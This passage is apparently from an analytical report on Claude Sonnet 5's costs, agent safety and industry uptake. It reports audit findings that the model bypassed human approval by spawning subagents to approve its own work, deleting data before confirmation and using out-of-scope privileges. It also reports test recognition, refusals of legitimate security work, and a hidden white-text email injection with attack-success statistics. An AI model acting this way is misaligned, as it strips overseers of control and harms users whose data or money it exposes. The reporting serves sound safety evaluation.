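In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, Willison (2026) ran several documents through both tokenizers. The English version of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 1.42 times as many tokens with the new tokenizer, above Anthropic's stated maximum. The ratio was 1.33 for the Spanish version, 1.27 for a long file of Python code and 1.01 for the Mandarin version. One formal document may not be typical of English, but even at 1.42 the reading price is $2.84 by the old token count, slightly below Sonnet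 4.6's. Customers who work in Chinese got nearly the whole one-third price cut.

Willison called the tokenizer "effectively a 30% price increase", and The Decoder accused Anthropic of habitually hiding price increases behind unchanged token rates. After a similar change in Opus 4.7, a user analysis of more than 483 submissions found that requests used 37.4% more tokens. Willison and The Decoder both treated $3 and $15 as Sonnet 5's normal price, which was reasonable at the time. Once Anthropic made the lower price permanent, Sonnet 5 no longer cost more than its predecessor for the same text. It could still cost more for the same task because it does more work.

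The tokenizer makes little difference to the comparison with Opus. Willison's counts for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 differ by at most six tokens on each document, and Opus 4.8 presumably tokenizes text the same way.

### How turns add up

The model rereads its whole context on every turn, so a customer pays for a file when the model first opens it and again on each later turn. The number of turns can therefore affect the cost of a task more than the price per token does. On AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, Sonnet 5 averaged 183 turns per task, while Opus 4.8 at max effort averaged 55, according to Artificial Analysis.

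Here is an illustration with invented sizes. Suppose the context starts at *c* tokens and grows by *s* tokens each turn. The model reads *c* tokens on the first turn, *c* + *s* on the second, *c* + 2*s* on the third, and so on. Over *n* turns it reads a total of

*nc* + *sn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of *n*, so doubling the length of a long run nearly quadruples the reading.

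The table covers only input and assumes a starting context of 10,000 tokens, with each turn adding 2,000. Its last row accounts for caching, in which Anthropic stores the context it has already processed and charges a tenth of the normal price to read it again. Adding new text to the cache costs a quarter more than normal input.

| Illustrative run | Opus 4.8, 55 turns | Sonnet 5, 183 turns | Sonnet 5, 55 turns |
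|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 3.5 million | 35.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Cost without caching | $17.60 | $70.27 | $7.04 |
| Cost with caching | $2.44 | $7.89 | $0.98 |

With equal turns, Sonnet 5 costs 40% as much as Opus, in line with their list prices. With 183 turns, it reads ten times as many tokens as Opus and costs four times as much. Caching cuts both bills by well over 80%, but Sonnet 5 still costs more than three times as much. In this example, Sonnet 5 stops being cheaper at about 90 turns without caching and 95 with it. It can use up to 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus and still be cheaper, but it reaches that limit with only about 1.7 times as many turns.

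Caching also depends on the agent not pausing for long. The standard cache lasts five minutes, so an agent that waits ten minutes for someone to approve a refund may have to process its whole context again at the higher price.

The example probably exaggerates the penalty for extra turns, because it assumes that both models add the same amount of text per turn. On CursorBench 3.2, a July edition of Cursor's coding test, Sonnet 5 took 86 steps per task at max effort and Opus 4.8 took 44. But Sonnet 5 wrote about 1,080 tokens per step and Opus about 1,620, and smaller steps fill a model's context more slowly.

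Compaction also lowers the cost. If a summary cut the context back to 10,000 tokens after every 61 turns, the 183-turn run would cost about $26 without caching, instead of $70. The actual cost would be a little higher, because the summary takes up space in the context and costs money to generate.

Cursor's figures support the main point that most of the money spent on agents goes on input. Sonnet 5 wrote about 93,000 tokens per task at max effort. Even at $15 per million, those tokens account for $1.39 of the average $6.45 bill, so nearly four fifths of the money went on input.

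### What testers measured

Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 at max effort cost $2.29 per task on its Intelligence Index, about 15% more than Opus 4.8. It used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took about three times as many turns on office work. The Decoder reported costs of $1.97 per task for Opus 4.8 and about $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6.

Artificial Analysis used the $3 and $15 prices that Anthropic later dropped. Customers have actually paid a third less for every part of the bill, which brings the average task to about $1.53, 22% less than Opus 4.8 and 27% more than Sonnet 4.6. The original figures imply that Sonnet 5 used roughly 1.9 times as many tokens as Opus, weighted by price. To cost less per task than Opus, it would have had to stay below 1.67 times at the planned price, but the limit at the current price is 2.5.

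Cursor's data allow the same comparison at every effort level. Its July figures also appear to use the higher price, since Cursor's changelog records a later correction for Sonnet 5. The fourth column below shows those figures reduced by a third.

| Effort | Sonnet 5 score | Cost at $3/$15 | Cost at $2/$10 | Opus 4.8 score | Opus 4.8 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.7% | $1.30 | $0.87 | 53.1% | $2.02 |
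| Medium | 52.4% | $2.16 | $1.44 | 56.1% | $2.81 |
| High | 56.9% | $3.19 | $2.13 | 58.0% | $3.15 |
| Extra high | 58.7% | $4.16 | $2.77 | 59.4% | $4.50 |
| Max | 61.5% | $6.45 | $4.30 | 62.3% | $5.77 |

At the planned price, three of Sonnet 5's five settings were a bad buy because some setting of Opus scored higher for less money. Sonnet 5 at medium, for instance, scored lower and cost more than Opus at low. At the actual price, three of Opus's five settings score lower and cost more than some setting of Sonnet. Some of these score differences are under a point, and Cursor warns that small gaps may be noise. Still, a customer choosing between the two models for coding had good reason to pick Opus in June, with the September price in mind, and Sonnet by mid-August.

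Each additional point costs steadily more as effort rises, from about 12 cents between low and medium to about 55 cents between extra high and max. On GDPval-AA, the test of office work, Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 took around six times as many turns at max as at low. Higher effort also takes longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 4.8 took an average of 8.8 minutes per coding task at medium effort and 17.7 at max.

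Anthropic's own charts show a similar trade-off. Anthropic plotted scores on FrontierCode, the test that maintainers of software projects wrote, against the average cost per task, using token counts from Cognition. That chart also prices Sonnet 5 at $3 and $15, so it overstates what customers pay by 50%. On web search, Anthropic's report says that Sonnet 5 is "comparable to" Opus 4.8 in accuracy at a given cost per task, which is a much weaker claim than the same performance at a lower price. The launch announcement says that Sonnet 5 covers a wider range of costs than Opus. Cursor's results are consistent with this, since one Sonnet 5 setting scores 48% for 87 cents and no Opus setting is that cheap.

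Price per token can also mislead when comparing models from different developers. Digital Trends had listed Sonnet 5 as cheaper than GPT-5.5, which was true per token. But Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Introducing FrontierCode* that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8. On CursorBench, GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 58.4% for $2.05, while Sonnet 5 scored 58.7% for $2.77 despite its lower price per token.

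### Failed attempts and people's time

These figures are averages over all attempts, including failed ones. If an attempt costs *a* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, a finished task costs *a*/*p* on average, as long as failures do no harm and someone can tell when they happen.

On easy work, such as complaints about cracked kettles, both models would probably handle nearly every case, and the shop would benefit from Sonnet 5's lower price. On hard work, Sonnet's lower success rate can cancel the saving. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a more difficult successor to the coding test that Anthropic used at launch, has 74 tasks. Sonnet 5 passed 14.6% of them and Opus 4.8 passed 21.1%, so Sonnet is cheaper per finished task only if each attempt costs less than 69% as much as an Opus attempt. On the Intelligence Index, a Sonnet attempt cost 78% as much. If that ratio held on Terminal-Bench, Opus would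 be cheaper per finished task.

The cost of checking the work can outweigh both. The two models differ by 44 cents per task on the Intelligence Index. A reviewer paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents a minute, so the employer loses money by choosing Sonnet 5 if its work takes one more minute to review. Token prices matter most when software checks the work, as in the refund program's tests, or when a company runs so many small tasks that nobody reviews them individually.

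### Companies start to ration

Many businesses had stopped treating AI as a minor expense before Sonnet 5 came out. In April, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said computing cost his team far more than its employees did, according to Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (2026). A research team at Nvidia isn't a typical office, but Uber had a similar problem. Its engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget in about four months, and Uber then set a limit of $1,500 a month.

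Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, says that limit applies to each employee. Zhang Yaqi's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (roughly, "From token race to token saving"), on Wallstreetcn, says it applies to each tool an employee uses, which would allow considerably more spending. Landymore also cites data from Ramp, a business credit card company, showing that the heaviest users of AI spent about $7,500 per employee each month, or $90,000 a year, which is as much as many salaries. At $1.53 a task, $7,500 would pay for about 4,900 Intelligence Index tasks, so these companies were presumably running many agents, giving them much longer jobs, or using more expensive models.

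Zhang says agents tripled companies' bills by calling the model repeatedly, even as the price of a token fell. This is the effect in the illustrative run above, repeated across a workforce.

Agents were only part of the reason, though. Amazon had ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and some used extra tokens to raise their rank. Meta had counted AI use in performance reviews. Some of the spending was waste that managers had encouraged, and a cheaper model wouldn't have fixed that. Both companies later dropped their rankings. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 17 June that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use.

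The bank Citi is the clearest example of a company giving up large models to save money. It switched off Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its staff on 24 June, six days before Sonnet 5's release, according to Lucas Nolan's *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media. According to an internal email, these models used far more credits per interaction. Citi told employees to use an older OpenAI model for simple questions and to keep higher-tier models such as Sonnet 4.6 for complex design decisions.

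Citi was the kind of customer Anthropic hoped to reach with a cheaper agent. But Citi acted after its supplier switched from a flat subscription to charges based on use, so it may have been reacting to the new billing as much as to any growth in use. An administrator who replaced Opus with Sonnet 5 could also have saved less than expected if everyone was allowed to run it at max effort.

Other companies refused to ration AI use. Databricks sells a tool that lets businesses cap their AI spending, but its head of engineering said it set no limit for its own engineers. That can make sense if the work is worth more than the tokens, since a cap restricts useful work as well as waste. Concern about bills continued into the autumn, when Hale (2026) warned in *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* that agents might have been "let loose" to run up huge costs.

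Companies do not appear to have switched to Sonnet 5 quickly. Willison (2026) published Ramp's breakdown of what its customers spent on Anthropic's models in July, the first full month after the launch. Opus 4.8 received 28.0% of the money, Sonnet 4.6 received 8.3% and Sonnet 5 received 3.6%. Shares of spending understate the use of cheaper models, because each dollar buys more tokens. After a rough adjustment for price, Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 shrinks from nearly eight times to about three times. Companies also take time to test a new model before switching.

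### Cheaper rivals

Companies can also save money by moving work away from Anthropic. Axios had reported at the launch that some were moving to cheaper Chinese models, and Zhang found that more companies were sending simple tasks to cheaper or open-source models. Executives at Palantir and Box, two business software companies, said demand for this was growing quickly. None of these accounts includes a figure for how much work moved.

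The possible savings are better documented. In June, Artificial Analysis found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored about 90 Elo points below Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase for less than a quarter of the cost. By the standard Elo formula, GLM-5.2 would produce the better work in about 37% of comparisons, and many companies would accept that rate at that price. On CursorBench in July, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 59.7% for $1.89, a higher score at a lower cost than Sonnet 5 at extra high effort.

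The advantage was smaller on difficult tasks. GLM-5.2 passed 5.1% of Terminal-Bench 3.0, about a quarter of Opus 4.8's rate, so each attempt would need to cost about a quarter as much for a finished task to cost the same. It ran in Claude Code, a harness built for Anthropic's models, which may have lowered its score. On CursorBench 4.0, a harder edition from the autumn, its successor, GLM 5.3, scored 42.6% at max effort and cost $5.05 per task, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 47.8% at $1.20 per task.

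OpenAI made the sharpest price cut. Around the end of July, Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* listed GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, at $0.39 per task at max effort, down from $1.97. The scores and token counts hadn't changed, so OpenAI must have cut the price by about 80%. The midrange Terra became 20% cheaper. Luna scored 61.1%, almost the same as Sonnet 5's 61.5%, at less than a tenth of the cost.

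Anthropic cancelled its price rise soon afterwards. It didn't say OpenAI's cuts were the reason, and the order of events doesn't prove they were. But that sequence is much better evidence of a price war than journalists had in June. Anthropic later cut the price of its larger models. In September, Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 5.

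For agents, Opus 5.5's cheaper caching may matter more. Reading stored context costs $0.20 per million tokens, the same as for Sonnet 5. In the illustrative 55-turn run, Opus 5.5 would cost $1.27 and Sonnet 5 $0.98. Sonnet 5 is 60% cheaper than Opus 4.8 but only 23% cheaper than Opus 5.5, because most of what an agent reads costs the same with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5.

The newer models also need fewer steps. On CursorBench 4.0, Sonnet 5 at max effort scored 34.1%, taking 140 steps and costing $7.17 per task. Sonnet 5.5 at low effort scored 35.8%, with 18 steps and a cost of $0.37. A pricing adjustment for Sonnet 5.5, noted in the changelog, may account for a little of the cost gap, but Sonnet 5.5 also wrote less than a tenth as many tokens. Cursor had dropped Sonnet 5 from the list by the next edition, CursorBench 4.1.

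## Whether it can be trusted to act unsupervised

Anthropic's tests suggest that Sonnet 5 is hard for outsiders to hijack, and much harder than Sonnet 4.6. The results on the model's own conduct are less reassuring, because it sometimes gets around requirements for human approval. A business could reasonably let it work alone on jobs that are easy to undo and involve nothing confidential. Before letting it make payments, delete data or open private files, the business would want limits that the model can't change.

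### Why acting is riskier than answering

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), an engineering article published a month before the launch, splits the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

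The refund example shows how the total risk can rise while the model improves. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and can lose the shop at most £40 each time. The expected loss is at most 40p a case. If a better model makes the mistake in only 0.1% of cases, but the shop lets it use an account holding £40,000, the expected loss could reach £40 a case.

An agent also reads more text from strangers. Most of the text in a chat comes from the user, who rarely wants the assistant to work against them, but an agent reads emails, web pages and files that anyone could have written. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that this matters for other companies' models too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat seldom worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content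 succeeded more often.

### An email with a hidden instruction

Suppose the shop lets Sonnet 5 sort its incoming email. One message is a complaint about a cracked kettle. It also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the last month's customer emails to an outside address.

An employee would see only the complaint. The model receives the whole message as text, in the same context as the shop's own instructions, and has to work out which sentences are orders and which are part of the email. If it mistakes part of the email for an order, it forwards the emails. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

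The attack needs an agent with both access to private data and the power to act, because the agent has to read the shop's emails and then send them to the attacker. An agent with both lets the attacker steal the data without breaking into any computer. Anthropic calls this combination especially dangerous, and adds that one poisoned web page or shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim.

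The victim of an indirect prompt injection may never find out about it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the assistant does both and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary. The record of its tool calls would show what happened, but such records are usually too long and complicated for people to check.

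### How often the attacks worked

That scenario comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and some attempts succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

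Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty for Sonnet 5, paying expert attackers for successful attacks. They worked on 11 new scenarios without knowing which model they faced. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same attack success rate, 0.19%, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The set-up didn't favour Claude, because the Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while the other companies' models ran as their customers get them.

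Anthropic also ran three tests of its own. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the models could think before acting.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, 11 scenarios | 0.19% | 1.41% | 0.19% | – |
| Web browser, 129 environments | 0.93% | 50.7% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 0.31% | 12.71% | 7.03% | 0.09% |
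| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 2.25% | 12.0% | 7.14% | 1.46% |

The browser test shows the largest improvement. Professional attackers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic chose 129 environments where the model was certain to see them, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. Each environment allowed ten attempts, and software checked whether each attack worked. Sonnet 5's 0.93% rate represents 12 successful attacks in 1,290 attempts, and those successes occurred in nine environments. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 98 environments.

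The browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, a far more capable model, so more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between capability and resistance across 13 models, and it could have been due to chance.

With Anthropic's new browser safeguards switched on, no attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. By a common rule of thumb, the true rate could still be up to about 2.3% of environments (3 ÷ 129). The safeguards are separate from the model, so a developer who builds a browser agent with other software may not have them.

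Sonnet 5 was most vulnerable to attack during computer use. Even with safeguards on, attackers succeeded at least once in 4 of the 14 scenarios. With thinking off and no safeguards, 6.04% of attempts worked. In the bug bounty, it was weakest at tool use, the kind of work the shop's refund agent does. Attackers succeeded there 0.35% of the time against Sonnet 5 and never against Opus 4.8.

### Tests that were harder on Sonnet 4.6

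The coding test exaggerates the improvement. It uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets better with practice. Shade had practised on earlier models, including Sonnet 4.6, before Anthropic used it against Sonnet 5 on the same scenarios. The attacks were therefore developed partly against Sonnet 4.6 but not against Sonnet 5. Anthropic acknowledges this and gives the same warning about a new Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks, which came from a contest that included Sonnet 4.6 as a target.

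How well an attack works on other models depends heavily on which model it was developed against. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, never succeeded on Opus 4.5.

Anthropic doesn't give this warning about the bug bounty or the browser test, so those are the better comparisons with Sonnet 4.6. They still show a large improvement.

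The coding result may also make Sonnet 5 look safer than it is, because a real attacker could practise on Sonnet 5 itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but attacks tailored to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Another reason the bug bounty is stronger evidence than the coding test is that people attacked Sonnet 5 directly and could adjust after each failure.

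### Why a fraction of a percent still matters

If a million agents each faced one attack and 0.19% of the attacks worked, as in the bounty, attackers would hijack 1,900 agents. The real number could be higher, because the bounty's average includes many weak attempts. A real attacker could experiment in private and publish only an attack that works.

Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when repeated on the same model. If 10,000 agents read a page containing such an attack, it could hijack 5,000 of them. The 0.19% figure is therefore more useful for estimating how long an attacker must search for one that works. If each attempt had an independent 0.19% chance, the attacker would need about 365 attempts for an even chance of success, which isn't many for a computer program.

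An attacker's repeated attempts aren't really independent. VentureBeat reported on a test of the earlier Opus 4.6 in which 17.8% of first attempts succeeded and 78.6% of attackers had got through by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, practically all the attackers would have got through by then. Persistence clearly helps, but some set-ups seem to resist however often the attacker tries.

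The attackers in these tests could see the set-up and try as often as the rules allowed. Real attackers usually don't know what instructions and tools an agent has, and repeated failures may attract attention. Most would probably succeed less often than those in the tests, but a single good attack could still do widespread damage.

Few people in the industry seem to consider prompt injection solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

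Businesses can limit the damage without waiting for a better model. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text out of decisions about what to do next. The shop could let its email agent reply only to the person who wrote in. The hidden line could still fool the model, but the harness would block it from sending the customer emails to anyone else.

### Harmful requests from users

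Sometimes the user is the one trying to cause harm. Anthropic tested this in Claude Code with 61 malicious requests, such as to write malware or software to spy on someone, and 61 legitimate requests that sound suspicious, such as to test a website for weaknesses. It gave the model each request ten times.

| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with legitimate ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
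| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |

Compared with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 complied with about a third as many malicious requests but failed to help with about three times as many legitimate ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common malicious requests are. If 1% of sensitive requests like these were malicious, then out of 10,000, Sonnet 5 would stop about 16 more malicious requests and turn away about 570 more legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile, since one piece of malware can harm thousands of people. But it would hinder security staff, especially when the agent is working overnight and nobody is there to explain the request.

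Opus 4.8 refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 5 and helped with more legitimate ones, so some of Sonnet 5's failures to help with legitimate requests were avoidable.

Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful computer-use tasks, including surveillance and spreading harmful content. Sonnet 5 refused 84.7% of them, almost exactly the same share as Sonnet 4.6. In ordinary conversation in the Claude app, 99.2% of Sonnet 5's responses to harmful requests were harmless. The tests use different requests, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to handle harmful requests more reliably in conversation than when it is using a computer.

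### What the model does on its own initiative

An agent can also cause trouble when nobody wants it to. Anthropic looks for this with an automated behavioural audit. The audit runs twice through each of about 1,450 situations, most written by people. An investigator model plays the user, gives the tested model tools, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A third model, Mythos Preview, reads the transcripts and scores them for dozens of problems, such as deceiving the user or helping with fraud.

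Some runs use real but isolated computers, and some continue actual sessions of Anthropic's staff using Claude. This makes these runs harder to tell from ordinary work.

Sonnet 5 behaved better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but worse than Opus 4.8. It was less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit limits, take reckless actions, or claim to have finished work that it hadn't. But it was somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions from the business running it, such as to pretend to be human when a customer asked if it was. Anthropic says this remained rare.

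The most important finding for unsupervised work is that Sonnet 5 sometimes bypassed human approval. It created subagents to approve its own work, deleted information after someone had asked it to confirm first, and used privileges that were clearly outside its task. Anthropic calls this behaviour "noticeably frequent" but also rare overall, and slightly more common than in its more capable models. Even rare bypasses matter because many businesses rely on approval as their main protection when they give an agent more freedom.

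The shop might require an employee to approve refunds over £50. If that rule is only in the model's instructions, a subagent could approve the refund and the money would go out. The shop could prevent this by making the payment system require a code that only employees have.

The audit can't show how often any of this would happen in a real business. Most of the bad behaviour appeared only after the investigator tried to provoke it, and the average scores depend on which situations Anthropic included, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. The investigator and the judge are also Anthropic models, so they could share blind spots with the model they test.

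People who leave an agent alone rely heavily on its reports. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Sonnet 5 lied in 3.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6.1% for Opus 4.8. Another test gave the models data analysis tasks with a planted flaw, such as code that recorded broken measurements as zero. Models that failed usually noticed that something looked wrong but reported the numbers anyway. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but better than earlier models.

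Sonnet 5 also seems to be bad at hiding what it is doing. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic told it to complete an ordinary job and a harmful one without alerting another model that was watching. It almost never managed this when the other model could read its reasoning, because it mentioned the harmful job there every time, even when told not to. A business that monitors its agents would therefore have a good chance of catching deliberate sabotage. But a monitor may catch one of the approval shortcuts only after the money is gone.

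### When the model recognises a test

In about 6% of the audit's transcripts, Sonnet 5 wrote that it might be in a test. In one of these, a blatant fraud scenario, its reasoning referred to "a simulated environment for an AI agent evaluation". If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, it will behave worse in real use than its test results suggest.

Recognising 6% of tests wouldn't distort the results much by itself. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs but never when it recognises a test. Recognising 6% of tests would lower its measured rate only to about 1.9%. If it recognised half of them without mentioning it, the measured rate would be 1%. The effect could also be larger in the most extreme scenarios, where Sonnet 5 mentioned tests most often and where bad behaviour would do the most harm.

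To check whether the model recognized tests without saying so, Anthropic measured patterns in its internal activity that are associated with being tested. It also asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. Both methods separated completely simulated scenarios from real work fairly well, but they were less reliable with more realistic scenarios. The internal patterns didn't separate real work from scenarios built from real sessions, and the ratings didn't separate it from invented scenarios that ran on real computers.

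Anthropic calls the rate at which Sonnet 5 recognises tests "concerningly high", but has seen only modest effects on behaviour and thinks recognition is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Sonnet 5 also mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did. This weakens the comparison with Sonnet 4.6 in particular, because some of the apparent improvement in conduct could come from getting better at spotting tests.

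The prompt injection results have some support from outside the tests. Anthropic's staff complained that early versions of Sonnet 5 were too quick to suspect prompt injection during everyday work. This is a nuisance, but it suggests that the model is also cautious outside tests.

### Cybersecurity

A hijacked or misused agent can do more damage if it is good at breaking into computers. The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of this kind of ability. Anthropic did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 to do this, so it attributes whatever skill the model has to general improvement.

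In one test, developed with Firefox's maker, Mozilla, the model gets 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the browser. It has to turn one into an exploit, a program that uses the fault behind the crash to take control, and then copy a secret file. The test leaves out some of the browser's usual protections, so it is easier than a real attack.

Sonnet 5 produced no working exploit in 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8 produced 22 and Mythos 5 produced 221. Sonnet 5 got partway in 33 attempts, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic attributes this increase to greater general intelligence, but a difference of 11 in 250 attempts could also be due to chance.

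Results on the other tests are mixed. In a test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software, Sonnet 5 made at least some progress against 54.5% of the targets, up from 31.6% for Sonnet 4.6. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws from a description, it scored 52.7%, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. A model trained specifically for this work would probably have improved on both.

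Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off. The safeguards are classifiers, programs that check the model's exchanges for dangerous cybersecurity work in real time. They block plainly malicious requests and requests to write exploits, which defenders sometimes need but criminals could use. They allow searches for vulnerabilities, since most people who do this have good reasons. Security professionals can apply for an exemption. With the safeguards on, Sonnet 5 scored zero on all three tests.

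Sonnet 5.5, released three months later, did not share Sonnet 5's weak hacking skills. Anthropic judged it comparable to Opus 5 in cybersecurity and made it the first Sonnet to launch with safeguards like those on the company's most capable models.

### Findings since the launch

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from companies working with it, but Anthropic publishes more than its rivals. VentureBeat counted prompt injection results for four kinds of agent use in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, one in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, and none published by Google for its Gemini 3 models.

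An outside test of a later model gives some reason for caution. Since mid-August, Claude Code has started by default in Auto Mode, in which a safety classifier replaces requests for human approval. Anthropic commissioned a test of Opus 5 in this mode, covering 72 scenarios ten times each, and no prompt injection attacks succeeded. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), then reported success rates of 60% to 80% with an attack that began with a simple request to summarise a website. The sample was small, and the result doesn't show how Sonnet 5 would have done, but one person still found a targeted attack that the commissioned test had missed.

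The same article advises people to isolate and monitor agents in every mode. Isolation can also fail. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in September that Claude agents had reached live computer systems during tests. Anthropic responded with real-time monitoring, stronger isolation and stricter controls on training.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the new model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits people set. Since Sonnet 5 went on sale, the company had expanded its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

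## Whether the industry was moving from chat to agents

The claim that AI was shifting from chatbots to agents was about a whole industry, so evidence about one Anthropic model can't settle it. By the end of June 2026, the largest developers were all selling agents, and some business customers were already getting most of their AI output from agents, but most individuals were still using chat.

### What rivals were selling

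At its I/O conference in May, Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that keeps working after its user closes the laptop or locks the phone. Duke University (2026) summed up the event as a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that takes action. Journalists described Sonnet 5 in similar terms a month later.

Spark can work alone because it runs on Google's computers instead of the user's. The user gives it an objective, and it works through their Gmail, Docs and Sheets. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), which announced the Australian release on 29 July, gives the example of a parent who has Spark go through scattered school emails to avoid missing a permission slip deadline. A Mac version can also sort downloaded PDFs into folders, according to Google's *Gemini Spark updates*.

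In May, some of Spark's most useful functions were still only planned. Android Authority reported that Google intended to let Spark make purchases within months and to connect it to services such as OpenTable, which takes restaurant bookings, though users would still have to approve high-stakes actions. With these additions, Spark might have reserved the table in Bath that Claude and ChatGPT left to Barlow. Google first offered Spark only to selected testers and American subscribers to its AI Ultra plan.

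OpenAI reached the same market from programming. It released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool for writing software, added a desktop app in February 2026, and by June was promoting it for general office work. A request to Codex starts an agent that can work for minutes or hours, opening files, running commands and writing or changing documents. Meanwhile, the user can start more agents on other jobs and step in when one needs an answer or a correction. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported over 5 million weekly users on 2 June. About a fifth of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, and they mostly used it to make things like reports and spreadsheets.

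*Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* (Hale, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Cowork gained a cloud option in July. The press was therefore right that products were moving toward agents, but all of these companies were adding agents while continuing to sell chat.

### OpenAI's count of its own users

The best evidence of how many people took up agents comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the study that Axios cited at the Sonnet 5 launch. It compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT among individuals on personal plans (including free ones), members of organisations on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. The researchers used software to classify the requests, so they didn't read anyone's messages. They compared the two products by counting output tokens, the units of text that the models wrote.

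| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex at all | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran several agents at once during a week | 36% | 33% | 89% |

Codex's share of tokens is much larger than its share of users because its few users use it heavily. If 1% of individuals had produced 16.5% of the text through Codex, each of them would have got about 20 times as much text from Codex as the average individual got from ChatGPT (16.5 ÷ 0.835). Fewer than 1% of individuals used Codex, so the actual ratio was higher. In organisations, the ratio was about ten.

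The same thing happens within a single profession. Codex produced 26.8% of the AI text that the average engineer in an outside organisation received, but 88.3% of the AI text that all those engineers received in total. Someone reading a headline about total tokens could therefore conclude that engineers have moved to agents when most haven't.

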